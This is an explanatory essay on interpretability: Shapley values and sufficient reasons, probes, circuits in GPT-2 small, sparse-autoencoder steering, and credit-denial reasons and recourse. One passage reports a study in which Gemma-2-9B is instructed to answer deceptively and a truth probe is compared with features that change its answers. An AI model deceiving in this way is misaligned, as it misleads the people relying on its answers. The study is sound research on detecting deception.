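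*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examines whether more serious conflicts exist for yes-or-no functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that functions of at most four variables can produce them. A feature in no sufficient reason can outrank one that belongs to a sufficient reason, have a nonzero score while the other has zero, or even have the largest score of all. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the largest absolute score goes to the only feature that appears in no sufficient reason. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) presents another such case, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) extends the findings to classifiers with more than two outcomes.

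This can happen in a small model with two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 2 when x₂ = 1 and −2 when x₂ = 0. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the value of x₁ alone guarantees the output, so x₂ appears in no sufficient reason.

The average output is 0.5. Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 0.5. Revealing x₂ first raises it to 1.5, and revealing x₁ after that lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.5. The gain and the loss cancel out, so x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ gets the full 0.5.

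This calculation is correct. A Shapley value measures how far a feature moves the expected output on average, while a sufficient reason concerns what fixes the output. If the output is an amount of money, a user may want to know that x₂ = 1 raises it on average. In the coin case, the negative score for C correctly reflects that C = 0 makes a majority of ones less likely. But these examples refute the common reading that a feature with a score of zero played no part in the decision and that the feature with the top score decided it.

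They don't show how often the problem affects models people use in practice. Another complication is that SHAP software usually approximates Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly.

In 2024 Olivier Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva traced the problem to the choice of v and proposed replacing it while keeping Shapley's formula. One such replacement sets v(S) to 1 if the known values guarantee the decision and to 0 otherwise. With this v, at A = B = 1 and C = 0, coins A and B get 0.5 each, while C and Z get 0. At A = B = C = 1, each coin gets one third. In the small model, x₁ gets all the credit.

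Jinqiang Yu, Alexey Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey had proposed another score in 2023, the share of a decision's sufficient reasons that contain the feature. When all three coins show 1, each coin scores two thirds and Z scores zero. Both corrections agree with sufficient reasons by design, but they are also hard to compute, as sufficient reasons are, and they omit that C pointed the other way.

### Should redundant features get credit?

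Biologists working on the all-relevant problem want to know about every gene that carries a signal, even if one would be enough for prediction. For that purpose, credit for Z can be useful. It has looked like a defect so far because the question was what a model depends on.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) develop a score for this purpose in *Disentangled Feature Importance*. They start with two exact copies of a feature. A score based on leaving a feature out gives both copies zero. Zero is appropriate for someone choosing which measurements to buy, but a reader who takes it to mean "unrelated to the outcome" will be wrong about both copies.

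Their method has three steps:

1. Translate the features into a set of hidden variables that are independent of each other.
2. Measure how much each hidden variable contributes to predicting the target.
3. Pass that importance back to the original features, in proportion to the square of how strongly each one varies with each hidden variable.

In Du and colleagues' example with two copies, each copy receives the entire predictive signal, even if one has a weight of zero in the formula for the target. They warn that a high score is no evidence that a feature is indispensable or belongs in a minimal set.

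The scores also depend on how the analyst constructs the hidden variables. For linear models with normally distributed features, one construction reproduces a classical way of dividing up the predictable variation, and would give each of the two copies half the signal instead of all of it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that changing the construction changes what the scores estimate, so analysts should report which one they used.

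*Marginal contribution importance*, which Amnon Catav and colleagues proposed in 2021, is simpler to define. It is the largest amount of information that a feature adds to any set of other features. Z adds the most, 0.531 bits, when nothing else is known, and each coin adds the most, 0.5 bits, when the other two coins are known. Adding an exact copy of a feature to the table leaves the other scores unchanged. The score is above zero for exactly the features that are strongly or weakly relevant, so it gives a graded answer to the all-relevant problem and is just as hard to compute.

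Reyero Lobo and colleagues take the opposite position. Under their *minimal axiom*, a feature's importance should be zero exactly when its net-predictive information is zero. They assume no feature is an exact function of the others, which rules out exact copies.

Conditional Shapley values fail this test even when they measure information about the target instead of a model's output. In the majority example, Shapley's formula divides the 1 bit into 0.302 for Z and 0.233 for each coin. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that permutation importance passes, as does a version of global Shapley importance that fills in absent features independently. Both pass because the best possible model doesn't use a redundant feature, so shuffling that feature doesn't worsen its predictions.

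This result applies to an ideal model, which actual models approach only with enough data and suitable training. The forests that Hooker and Mentch studied, for example, depended on a useless feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested many kinds of models and found that they mostly rely on the informative features, but report that there is no fully valid significance test for permutation importance.

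The two groups of researchers disagree about what importance should mean, even where they agree on the numbers. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use an example with two features that have a correlation of 0.6, where the target depends only on the first. The second feature explains 0.6² = 36% of the variation by itself and adds nothing once the first is known, so its conditional Shapley value is the average of 36% and 0%, which is 18%. The classical formula that Du and colleagues generalize also gives it 18%. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this a potential false discovery and criticize disentangled importance for inflating the scores of irrelevant features. Du and colleagues intend this result because the second feature carries part of the signal.

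Du and colleagues want a positive score for any feature that carries predictive signal, even if it adds nothing to the others. The minimal axiom requires that score to be zero, so no score can satisfy both. The minimal axiom is the better guide for choosing which features to measure in future, provided that close substitutes don't cause each other to be left out. It would exclude too many genes from a list of those that might belong to a disease process.

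Other impossibility results limit what any score can achieve. Caraker and colleagues showed that retraining can force a faithful ranking of correlated features to change. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit that doesn't depend on correlation. It covers scores, such as Shapley values, that add up to the difference between an output and a baseline and combine linearly when models are added together. For sufficiently flexible models, these scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting whether a small change to a feature would raise or lower the output. Someone who needs to know that can change the feature and rerun the model.

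## Information present in a neural network and information it uses

Attribution scores rate a model's inputs, but a neural network also has internal variables. It calculates its output in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called *activations*. To learn how a language model reaches an answer, researchers look for variables in its activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. These variables, too, can be easy to find without affecting the output.

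Suppose a tiny network for the coin example has two internal units. One holds the number of ones among A, B and C, and the other holds a copy of Z. The output is 1 if the first unit is above 1.5, and the second unit has no connection to the output. An observer who reads the second unit knows Z, although the network doesn't use that unit to compute its output. Without that unit, the observer could still predict Z with 90% accuracy from the count.

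### What a successful probe shows

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations, without changing the network. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information about the property. This is predictive relevance, with the property as the target and the activations as the features. The probe's success doesn't show that later layers use the information.

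A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, and then trained the same probes on a *control task*, in which every distinct word had one of 45 tags assigned at random. The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

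| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The largest probe can memorize almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points vs. 26.0).

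Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best solution to a control task is pure memorization, because each word always keeps the same tag, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probing method ranked last on selectivity, although its other experiments suggested the opposite.

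Researchers still use adapted versions of this control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognizing position alone. To rule this out, the study shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes did better than their controls across LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

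A control task can support the claim that a network's activations contain a property, but not that the network needs it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still identify the tense of new sentences. For one type of network, the probes were 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

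Most of this information came from pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the start of training. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of network from random embeddings, probe accuracy fell to 63.1% after training on past-tense sentences and 63.8% after training on mixed tenses. Both figures are still above chance, and accuracy was again almost the same whether or not tense could help.

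They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes detected the inserted letter well above chance. The probes did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

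### Removing a property and watching the behavior

If a network uses a property, removing that property from its activations should change what the network does. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this idea to BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe relied on from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

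Any large deletion could lower BERT's accuracy, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this test it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
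| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases well, yet deleting that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from deletion, but with so few properties, only a very strong correlation would be detectable.

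Removing information about grammatical relations required deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while removing information about where phrases end required deleting 22. Most of the damage in the first row therefore comes from deleting nearly all of the dimensions.

The result for phrases also depends on the test. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any deletion. Deleting information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. The corresponding random deletions lowered it only to 57.5% and 57.3%. BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a word.

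Another problem is that deleting one property can delete others that correlate with it. If someone applied this procedure to Z in the coin network, the first round would delete the unit that holds Z, which would not affect the output. But the count still predicts Z, so the procedure would then delete the count too, reducing the network's accuracy to chance. A careless reader would wrongly conclude that the network had depended on Z.

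Elazar and colleagues check whether a deletion removed more than the intended property by giving that property back as a separate input and retraining the last part of the model. In the coin network, this would raise accuracy to only 90%, not the original 100%, which would show that the deletion removed more than Z. In BERT, restoring the detailed part of speech brought accuracy back to 92.7%, but restoring grammatical relations brought it to only 73.8%.

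### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Probing starts with a property, but some researchers start with the network's components and look for a *circuit*, a small set of components that together produce a behavior. A circuit resembles a model core, but it is made of internal components instead of input features.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). GPT-2 small is a language model with 144 *attention heads*, components that move information from one position in a text to another. They chose unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two scores is 3.56.

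To find the components responsible, they replaced a head's activations with those from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They did this along one route through the network at a time, which let them separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect on other heads. They started from the heads that affect the output directly and worked backward. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, and its main part works in three steps:

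1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. The *name mover* heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

They removed a head by replacing its output with its average output over sentences that had the same structure but unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who and preserves the grammar. They did not set the output to zero because later parts of the network may rely on its usual level.

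They then tested the circuit in three ways. The *faithfulness* test removes everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behavior remains. The circuit kept 87% of the original score difference. The *minimality* test checks whether every component contributes, if necessary after removing others that do the same job. Every component passed, although some contributed only about 1% of the original difference.

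The third test, *completeness*, removes the same components from the circuit and from the whole model and compares the damage. It is necessary because a model may contain two parallel mechanisms, each sufficient on its own. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful, just as one data core is sufficient when there are several, but it would leave out the other mechanism.

The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random components or whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the components whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most, they found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. The circuit is therefore missing parts that the model can use for the task.

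Still, the circuit led to a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding such a sentence raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. The share was only 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" again. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

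### Backup heads

The three name mover heads have the largest positive direct effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues expected that removing all three would ruin the model's performance, but the score difference fell by only 5% because other heads started copying the name instead. They added the eight most influential of these other heads to the circuit as *backup name movers*.

The name mover heads in GPT-2 small would seem to barely matter if they were judged only by removing them, because removing some heads changes the behavior of others. The experiment therefore alters the mechanism it is supposed to measure. Testing components one at a time also fails for a majority vote of three identical copies, but there the remaining copies keep doing what they did before.

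Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But some of the compensation comes from two heads in GPT-2 small that aren't backups. These heads suppress the name that the name movers promote. When the name movers are removed, the two heads suppress that name less, so the answer's score falls less than expected. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to these two heads.

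Compensation also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed individual heads from another model, Pythia-1B, and ran it on a million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in its later layers. Removing a head therefore usually does some damage, but less than the head's direct contribution to the output would suggest.

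### How many circuits fit one network?

Wang and colleagues found one circuit, but others might explain the same behavior equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive-or.

They listed every subnetwork and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as "both inputs are 1" or "at least one input is 1". Each subnetwork had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden units.

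Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. For example, a program can compute exclusive-or by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. If some units hold the result of the first check, replacing their activations with those from another input should change the output as the algorithm predicts. The researchers tried two algorithms. Both passed this test perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

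The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

These counts overstate the problem for a method like Wang and colleagues' because they include every subnetwork that gives the right output. Requiring minimality would exclude circuits with surplus parts, and requiring completeness would exclude those that omit a parallel mechanism. Méloux and colleagues reply that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and that one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a circuit that offers a completely different explanation.

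They acknowledge that their networks are toys and that large language models may behave differently. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Some researchers don't mind having several explanations as long as each one lets them predict and control the model. But "the model computes it this way" is a stronger claim, and passing a swapping test isn't enough to support it.

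### Features that detect and features that change the output

Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. To get cleaner variables, researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Researchers call these directions features too, although the model computes them itself. They usually label an SAE feature by the text that activates it most strongly, and some then try to *steer* the model by amplifying the feature.

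Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether the features that detect a concept also make the model produce it. For each feature, they used its direction to estimate which 20 tokens it should promote. The feature's *input score* is the fraction of its top-activating tokens that are on this list. To get its *output score*, they amplified the feature on a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely the model became to produce a token on the list.

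The sample contained 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while the pattern was reversed in the last third. Few features scored high on both. A feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

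Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average number of promoted tokens in the generated text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. The increase is partly circular because the output score also measures how much a feature promotes those tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text on its concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, is a more independent test. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on it over previously published scores. In their own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (1.2 times as high). Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The evidence that detecting and producing are different roles is stronger than the evidence for a large gain in steering.

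*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports this distinction. Across several tasks and steering methods, it found that the features most strongly correlated with a behavior were not the best ones for producing it.

### Recent tests on language models

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) also directly compared a probe with the features that affect a model's answers. The probe uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B to detect whether a statement is true. The model was instructed to answer deceptively when labeling statements true or false.

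They ranked 16,384 SAE features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely a feature's direction lined up with the probe's, and the other measured how much a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. They then deleted equal numbers of features from different groups and counted how many answers changed:

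| Deleted features | Main test | Average of five repetitions | Separate test statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on both rankings | 13–27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High on the probe's ranking only | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the deletions did not simply break it. But the 27% comes from deleting 54 features, and the gap is much smaller on separate statements. Tiwari and colleagues also chose the features in the top row partly for their influence on the answer, which gave those features an advantage.

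The probe's ranking also ignored how active each feature was, and deleting a rarely active feature does almost nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, deleting the features they picked from the probe changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the same number of features from the original ranking. Part of the gap therefore comes from ignoring activity when ranking the features. The study is a preprint about one probe on one model, so its figures may not carry over to other probes or models.

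*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) offers a cleaner contrast because it varied whether the model needed the information. It gave language models sequences of symbols produced by a hidden process. In some sequences, the latest symbol was enough for a good prediction, while in others the model had to combine evidence from a long history. Predictions based on the latest symbol alone were easy to read from the activations in both cases, so a probe would not have distinguished them. But swapping that information changed the output strongly in the first case and had essentially no effect in the second.

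*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) divided the information in speech models about a speaker's emotion into a part aligned with the directions the model reads its answer from and a part outside them. Swapping the outside part never changed the measured effect on the answer by more than 0.0206. In one model, swapping the aligned part had an effect of 0.4983 near the output. But at a middle layer of that model, the two parts had equal effects, so information that seems unused near the output may have contributed earlier.

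A probe can be so accurate at every layer that it does not show where an intervention would work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports this for probes trained on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. Probes given all the activations were 100% accurate at all 32 layers. A probe restricted to a single direction was informative mainly in the first 16 layers, and it reached 100% at layer 5, where intervening along the same direction had its largest effect. A restricted probe can therefore narrow the search for where to intervene, although this one did not single out layer 5.

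### Do interventions create unnatural activations?

All these tests rely on the altered network still working in its usual way. But changing one part of the activations can produce combinations that never occur naturally, just as shuffling inputs can produce impossible cases. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r, and a researcher combines the horizontal position of the point (r, 0) with the vertical position of (0, r). The resulting point, (r, r), is about 1.41r from the center and therefore outside the circle.

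They also measured three common types of intervention in real networks, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction. All three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping activations along a direction can produce a false positive by making a model behave as if it used a variable that it normally doesn't use. For example, suppose the coin network has a third unit that is 0 for every real toss, and the output is 1 if the count plus twice the third unit is above 1.5. The unit that holds Z still has no connection to the output.

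Now a researcher swaps activations along the direction that points equally toward the Z unit and the third unit. The network is processing a toss with one 1 and Z = 0, and the swapped-in value comes from a toss with Z = 1. The swap raises both units by 0.5, so the total becomes 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 and the output changes from 0 to 1. The network seems to respond to Z, but the change came entirely through a unit that is never active on real inputs.

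Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers who use such swaps need further evidence that the direction matters in normal operation, not that they should give the swaps up. Méloux and colleagues describe a reply by Wu and colleagues (2024), who argued that an explanation found this way is still useful if it lets people predict and manipulate the model. That is a fair defense of using the method to control a model, but it doesn't address whether the explanation describes what the model does when nobody intervenes.

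Grant and colleagues likewise argue that the harm from an unnatural change depends on the claim. The change is harmless to a claim about the output if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute, just as changing the Z unit alone doesn't affect the coin network's output. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive, and it can then seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

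Researchers can reduce the risk by making smaller or more realistic changes. Wang and colleagues, for example, used averages instead of zeros. Tiwari and colleagues checked that deleting the shared features removed only 5.7% of the size of the activations on average and changed the model's next-token probabilities only slightly. Small changes can still point in an unnatural direction, so Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations to a method that learns which directions to swap. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate at producing the predicted behavior.

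## What goes wrong when only predictive features are reported

People often explain a model's decision by listing the features that best predict it. The list explains the decision only if the model used those features, changing them would change the decision, and the pattern holds for new cases. Features can predict a decision accurately without meeting these conditions.

### Reasons for refusing credit

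In the United States, a lender that refuses credit generally has to give the applicant its reasons, or say that the applicant can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the main reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just cite its internal policies or a failing score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors "actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, only factors in that system count, even if the applicant would find them puzzling. (The commentary's example is the age of a car.)

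The rule therefore concerns the model core, and a feature's ability to predict default doesn't make it a valid reason. Suppose a lender approves applicants when the majority of coins A, B and C is 1, and refuses someone with A = B = 0, C = 1 and Z = 0. The two common kinds of Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in absent features, give these scores:

| Feature | Independent version | Conditional version |
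|---|---|---|
| A | −0.333 | −0.192 |
| B | −0.333 | −0.192 |
| C | 0.167 | 0.127 |
| Z | 0 | −0.244 |

A lender that reports the features with the most negative scores would name A and B under the independent version, but would put Z first under the conditional version, even though the model never used Z. A lender that reported the best single predictor in its records would make the same mistake.

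Even methods that only name scored factors can disagree. The commentary describes two acceptable ones. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, but one uses the average of all applicants and the other uses the average of those who barely passed. In this invented scorecard, they give different main reasons:

| | Income | Repayment history |
|---|---|---|
| Points of the refused applicant | 20 | 38 |
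| Average of all applicants | 30 | 50 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 40 | 52 |
| Shortfall from all applicants | 10 | 12 |
| Shortfall from those who barely passed | 20 | 14 |

Repayment history is the main reason in the first comparison, and income is the main reason in the second. For a scorecard that adds up points, each shortfall is an independent Shapley value with the sign reversed, and the two comparisons differ only in the reference group. Both answers are true, but one explains why this person scored lower than a typical applicant, and the other explains why they scored lower than someone who was narrowly approved.

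In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they ran into such disagreements between explanations in their daily work. The data scientists had no principled way to choose between the conflicting explanations. This is also a legal problem for lenders, because a lender could choose a method that keeps an awkward reason off the notice.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, issued circulars on complex models in 2022 and 2023. In the first, it said that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. It also warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders have to be able to check the approximation. In the second, it told lenders not to pick the nearest item from its sample checklist if that item doesn't reflect the actual reason. Circulars are guidance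 that the bureau can withdraw, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

European law takes a similar position. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to explain the extent to which different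 personal data would have led to a different result.

That suggestion fits the model core well because it concerns what the system does when its inputs change. A list of features that predict default in the population would not show this.

### The same accuracy with different information inside

A lender can name the right features and still leave out something important about them. Mukhopadhyay compares two decision trees fitted to US census data, which predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Both are about 83.5% accurate. (Neither is a great success, since about 76% of the people in these data earn less than that, so always guessing "no" would be right 76% of the time.)

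One of the trees uses a feature called "relationship", with values such as "husband", "wife" and "unmarried". The value "husband" reveals both sex and marital status. On Mukhopadhyay's measure of how much protected information a tree lets through, this tree scores 0.195 and the other scores 0.00042. The first score is more than 400 times the second, but this difference doesn't show up in the accuracy figures.

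If a lender used the first tree, "relationship" would be an accurate reason for a refusal, because the tree scored it. But Regulation B also prohibits discrimination by sex and marital status, and someone who saw only the feature's name might not realize how much it reveals about both.

Mukhopadhyay's remedy is a second infogram, the fair infogram. Its vertical axis shows how much predictive information a feature adds beyond the protected attributes, instead of beyond all the other features. A feature that predicts well only because it stands in for sex or race lands at the bottom. *Admissible Machine Learning* applies this to about 93,000 mortgages, predicting whether a borrower got an unusually expensive loan. The fair infogram kept three of seven features: the loan amount, the property value and the ratio between them. The four it dropped included income and the ratio of debt to income.

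Using only the three features reduced accuracy modestly. *Admissible Machine Learning* reports that boosted trees had an AUC of 0.814 on test data with these features, compared with 0.835 with all seven. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The comparison doesn't show that the smaller model treats groups more evenly. Property values can also differ by race, and a feature that passes the test may still carry some information about protected attributes.

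### Advice that changes the score and advice that changes the outcome

Someone refused credit usually wants to know what to do about it. Researchers call advice on this *algorithmic recourse*. The simplest version finds the smallest change to the applicant's features that would reverse the decision.

Suppose the target is whether an applicant repays, and that it equals the majority of the coins. An applicant has A = 1 and B = C = Z = 0. The table shows what happens if they manage to change either Z or B, assuming that a real change in B leads to a fresh reading of Z:

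| Change | Rule that counts the coins | Rule that outputs Z | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z becomes 1 | refuses | approves | no repayment |
| B becomes 1 | approves | approves 90% of the time | repayment |

Advice to improve Z is useless if the lender counts the coins, even though Z is the best single predictor of repayment. If the lender uses Z, following the advice gets the applicant a loan, but the applicant then fails to repay it. Only the change in B helps both the applicant and the lender.

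Real credit data contain features like Z. In 2002 an executive at the retailer Canadian Tire studied what the company's cardholders had bought. As Charles Duhigg reported in *The New York Times* in 2009, people who bought felt pads to protect their floors from chair legs almost never missed a payment, while buyers of cheap motor oil missed payments much more often than buyers of an expensive brand. Careful people are presumably more likely to buy the pads, but buying them doesn't make anyone careful. If a bank advised applicants to buy them, the purchases would soon predict very little.

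In the coin example, the rule that outputs Z at first approves half of all applicants, and 90% of those it approves repay. If a fifth of the refused applicants find a way to set Z to 1, the share of approved applicants who repay falls to about 77%. If all of them do, the lender approves everyone and only half repay.

In 2023 Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup proposed recommending only changes that improve the real outcome, which should also lead an accurate model to accept the applicant. But to do this, researchers need to know which features causally influence repayment, and they can't determine that from the model or its training data.

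Causal relations between the features matter too. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera (2021) give the example of a bank that approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, for a total of $200,000. If only one number can change, the applicant needs a raise of $25,000 or another $5,000 in savings. But suppose that people save 30% of any raise. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to savings, and

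$85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

So an applicant who followed advice based on changing one feature at a time would seek a raise two and a half times as large as necessary. Setting one input and holding the others fixed is the right way to learn how the program works, but an applicant can't change the inputs separately.

### X-rays from another hospital

The hospital case described earlier shows how an accurate predictor can fail on new data. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had about 158,000 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two sources.

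A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 is less impressive than it looks, because ranking patients only by hospital system, without looking at their lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. That ranking did so well because roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and eight in ten of the images without pneumonia came from NIH.

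The study's closest figure to the 90% accuracy in Mukhopadhyay's retelling is 0.931, but that is an AUC and comes from two hospital systems combined. A network trained on Mount Sinai data alone had an AUC of 0.802 on Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on NIH images.

A network can only exploit the difference between hospitals if it can tell them apart. Zech and colleagues found that networks could identify the source of an image more than 99.9% of the time. To test whether the pneumonia network used this information, they built training sets that varied in how unequally pneumonia was divided between the hospitals. As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network exploited it more, and so did poorly on outside images. This is much better evidence than the correlation alone, because the researchers changed the correlation and the network's behavior changed with it.

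The numbers are from 2018 and newer networks may do better, but the problem doesn't depend on the type of network. In November 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling published a deliberately absurd test in which they trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. The networks had an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. A knee presumably doesn't show directly whether someone avoids either, but the images reveal things like the clinic, the equipment and the patient's sex, which are associated with what people eat and drink.

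A heat map of the pixels that matter most might look plausible for a knee or a lung, since most people would expect the network to use the bones. A doctor couldn't learn from the map whether the network will work at the next hospital, but could find out by testing the network there.

### A core set that contains the answer

Replacing the most predictive features with a core set doesn't remove these problems. The clearest example comes from data that the news organization ProPublica published in 2016 on COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The main file covers 7,214 people scored in Broward County, Florida, and the usual prediction target is whether police arrested them for a new crime within two years.

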